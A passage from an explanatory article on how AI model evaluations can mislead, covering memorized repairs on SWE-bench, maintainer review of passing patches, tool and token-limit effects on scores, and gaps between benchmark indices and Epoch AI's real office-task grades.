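These two faults make each other worse. A programmer who has never seen the original repair can hardly guess a name that the problem doesn't mention, but a model that has memorized the project's later code can supply it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. On such problems, a model can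 score higher because it has memorized more of the code rather than because it programs better.

OpenAI gives examples of memorised repairs but no count, so the size of their effect on scores is unclear. For now, it recommended replacing the benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

A repair can also pass the automatic checks without being good. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed, and would have rejected many of them. The repairs covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers applied a different standard from the checks, so this is closer to a change of labelling rule than to a failure on unfamiliar problems.

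The same model can also score differently on the same problems if its tools and token limits change. Epoch AI upgraded both for the test in February 2026, and the models it tested again did significantly better. Scores on an old and a new test are therefore comparable only if the model had equally good tools on both.

### Tied on benchmarks, apart at work

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. That round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

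In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a gap between the next versions of these models. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. The two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

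This difference shows that two models with about the same benchmark results can differ a lot on new work, as the tumour networks did at the fifth hospital. It isn't an OOD gap, because the index and the office grades use different scales. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Leaked questions probably don't explain the low grades here. Hong and colleagues found that the models often relied on their first attempt and preferred their own work to better work by people, which looks more like a missing skill.

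The index may also hide differences already present in the benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the scores of the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164 and led in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. New tasks that rely more on one skill than the index does could separate two such models without any change in how well either generalises.

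The test also has 11 tasks, so 17 points equals full marks on about two of them, and a slightly different selection could shrink or widen the difference. The order was reversed on GDPx, another new test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, gave models 206 tasks in fields including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though it was weak at software engineering. An employer can't tell from either result which model will be better at a different job.

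### New tests on which models did well

Recent models have also done very well on tests meant to be unfamiliar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar environments that it has to explore. The model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model had become better at exploring and solving unfamiliar environments and more efficient at learning how to do so. Practice on similar environments may have helped, but memorised answers alone would not be enough for this kind of test.

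GPT-6 Astra also scored 98% (97.6% according to the technology newsletter Latent Space) on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. These scores are so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer show which of two strong models generalises better.

Open problems in mathematics are the clearest case, because a solution that nobody has found can't have leaked into the training data. OpenAI reports that Astra has helped to solve some long-standing ones, so the model can do more than repeat or slightly alter what it has seen. But mathematicians rarely hear about the problems a model fails on, and a list of solved problems can't show how much accuracy the model loses on unfamiliar ones.
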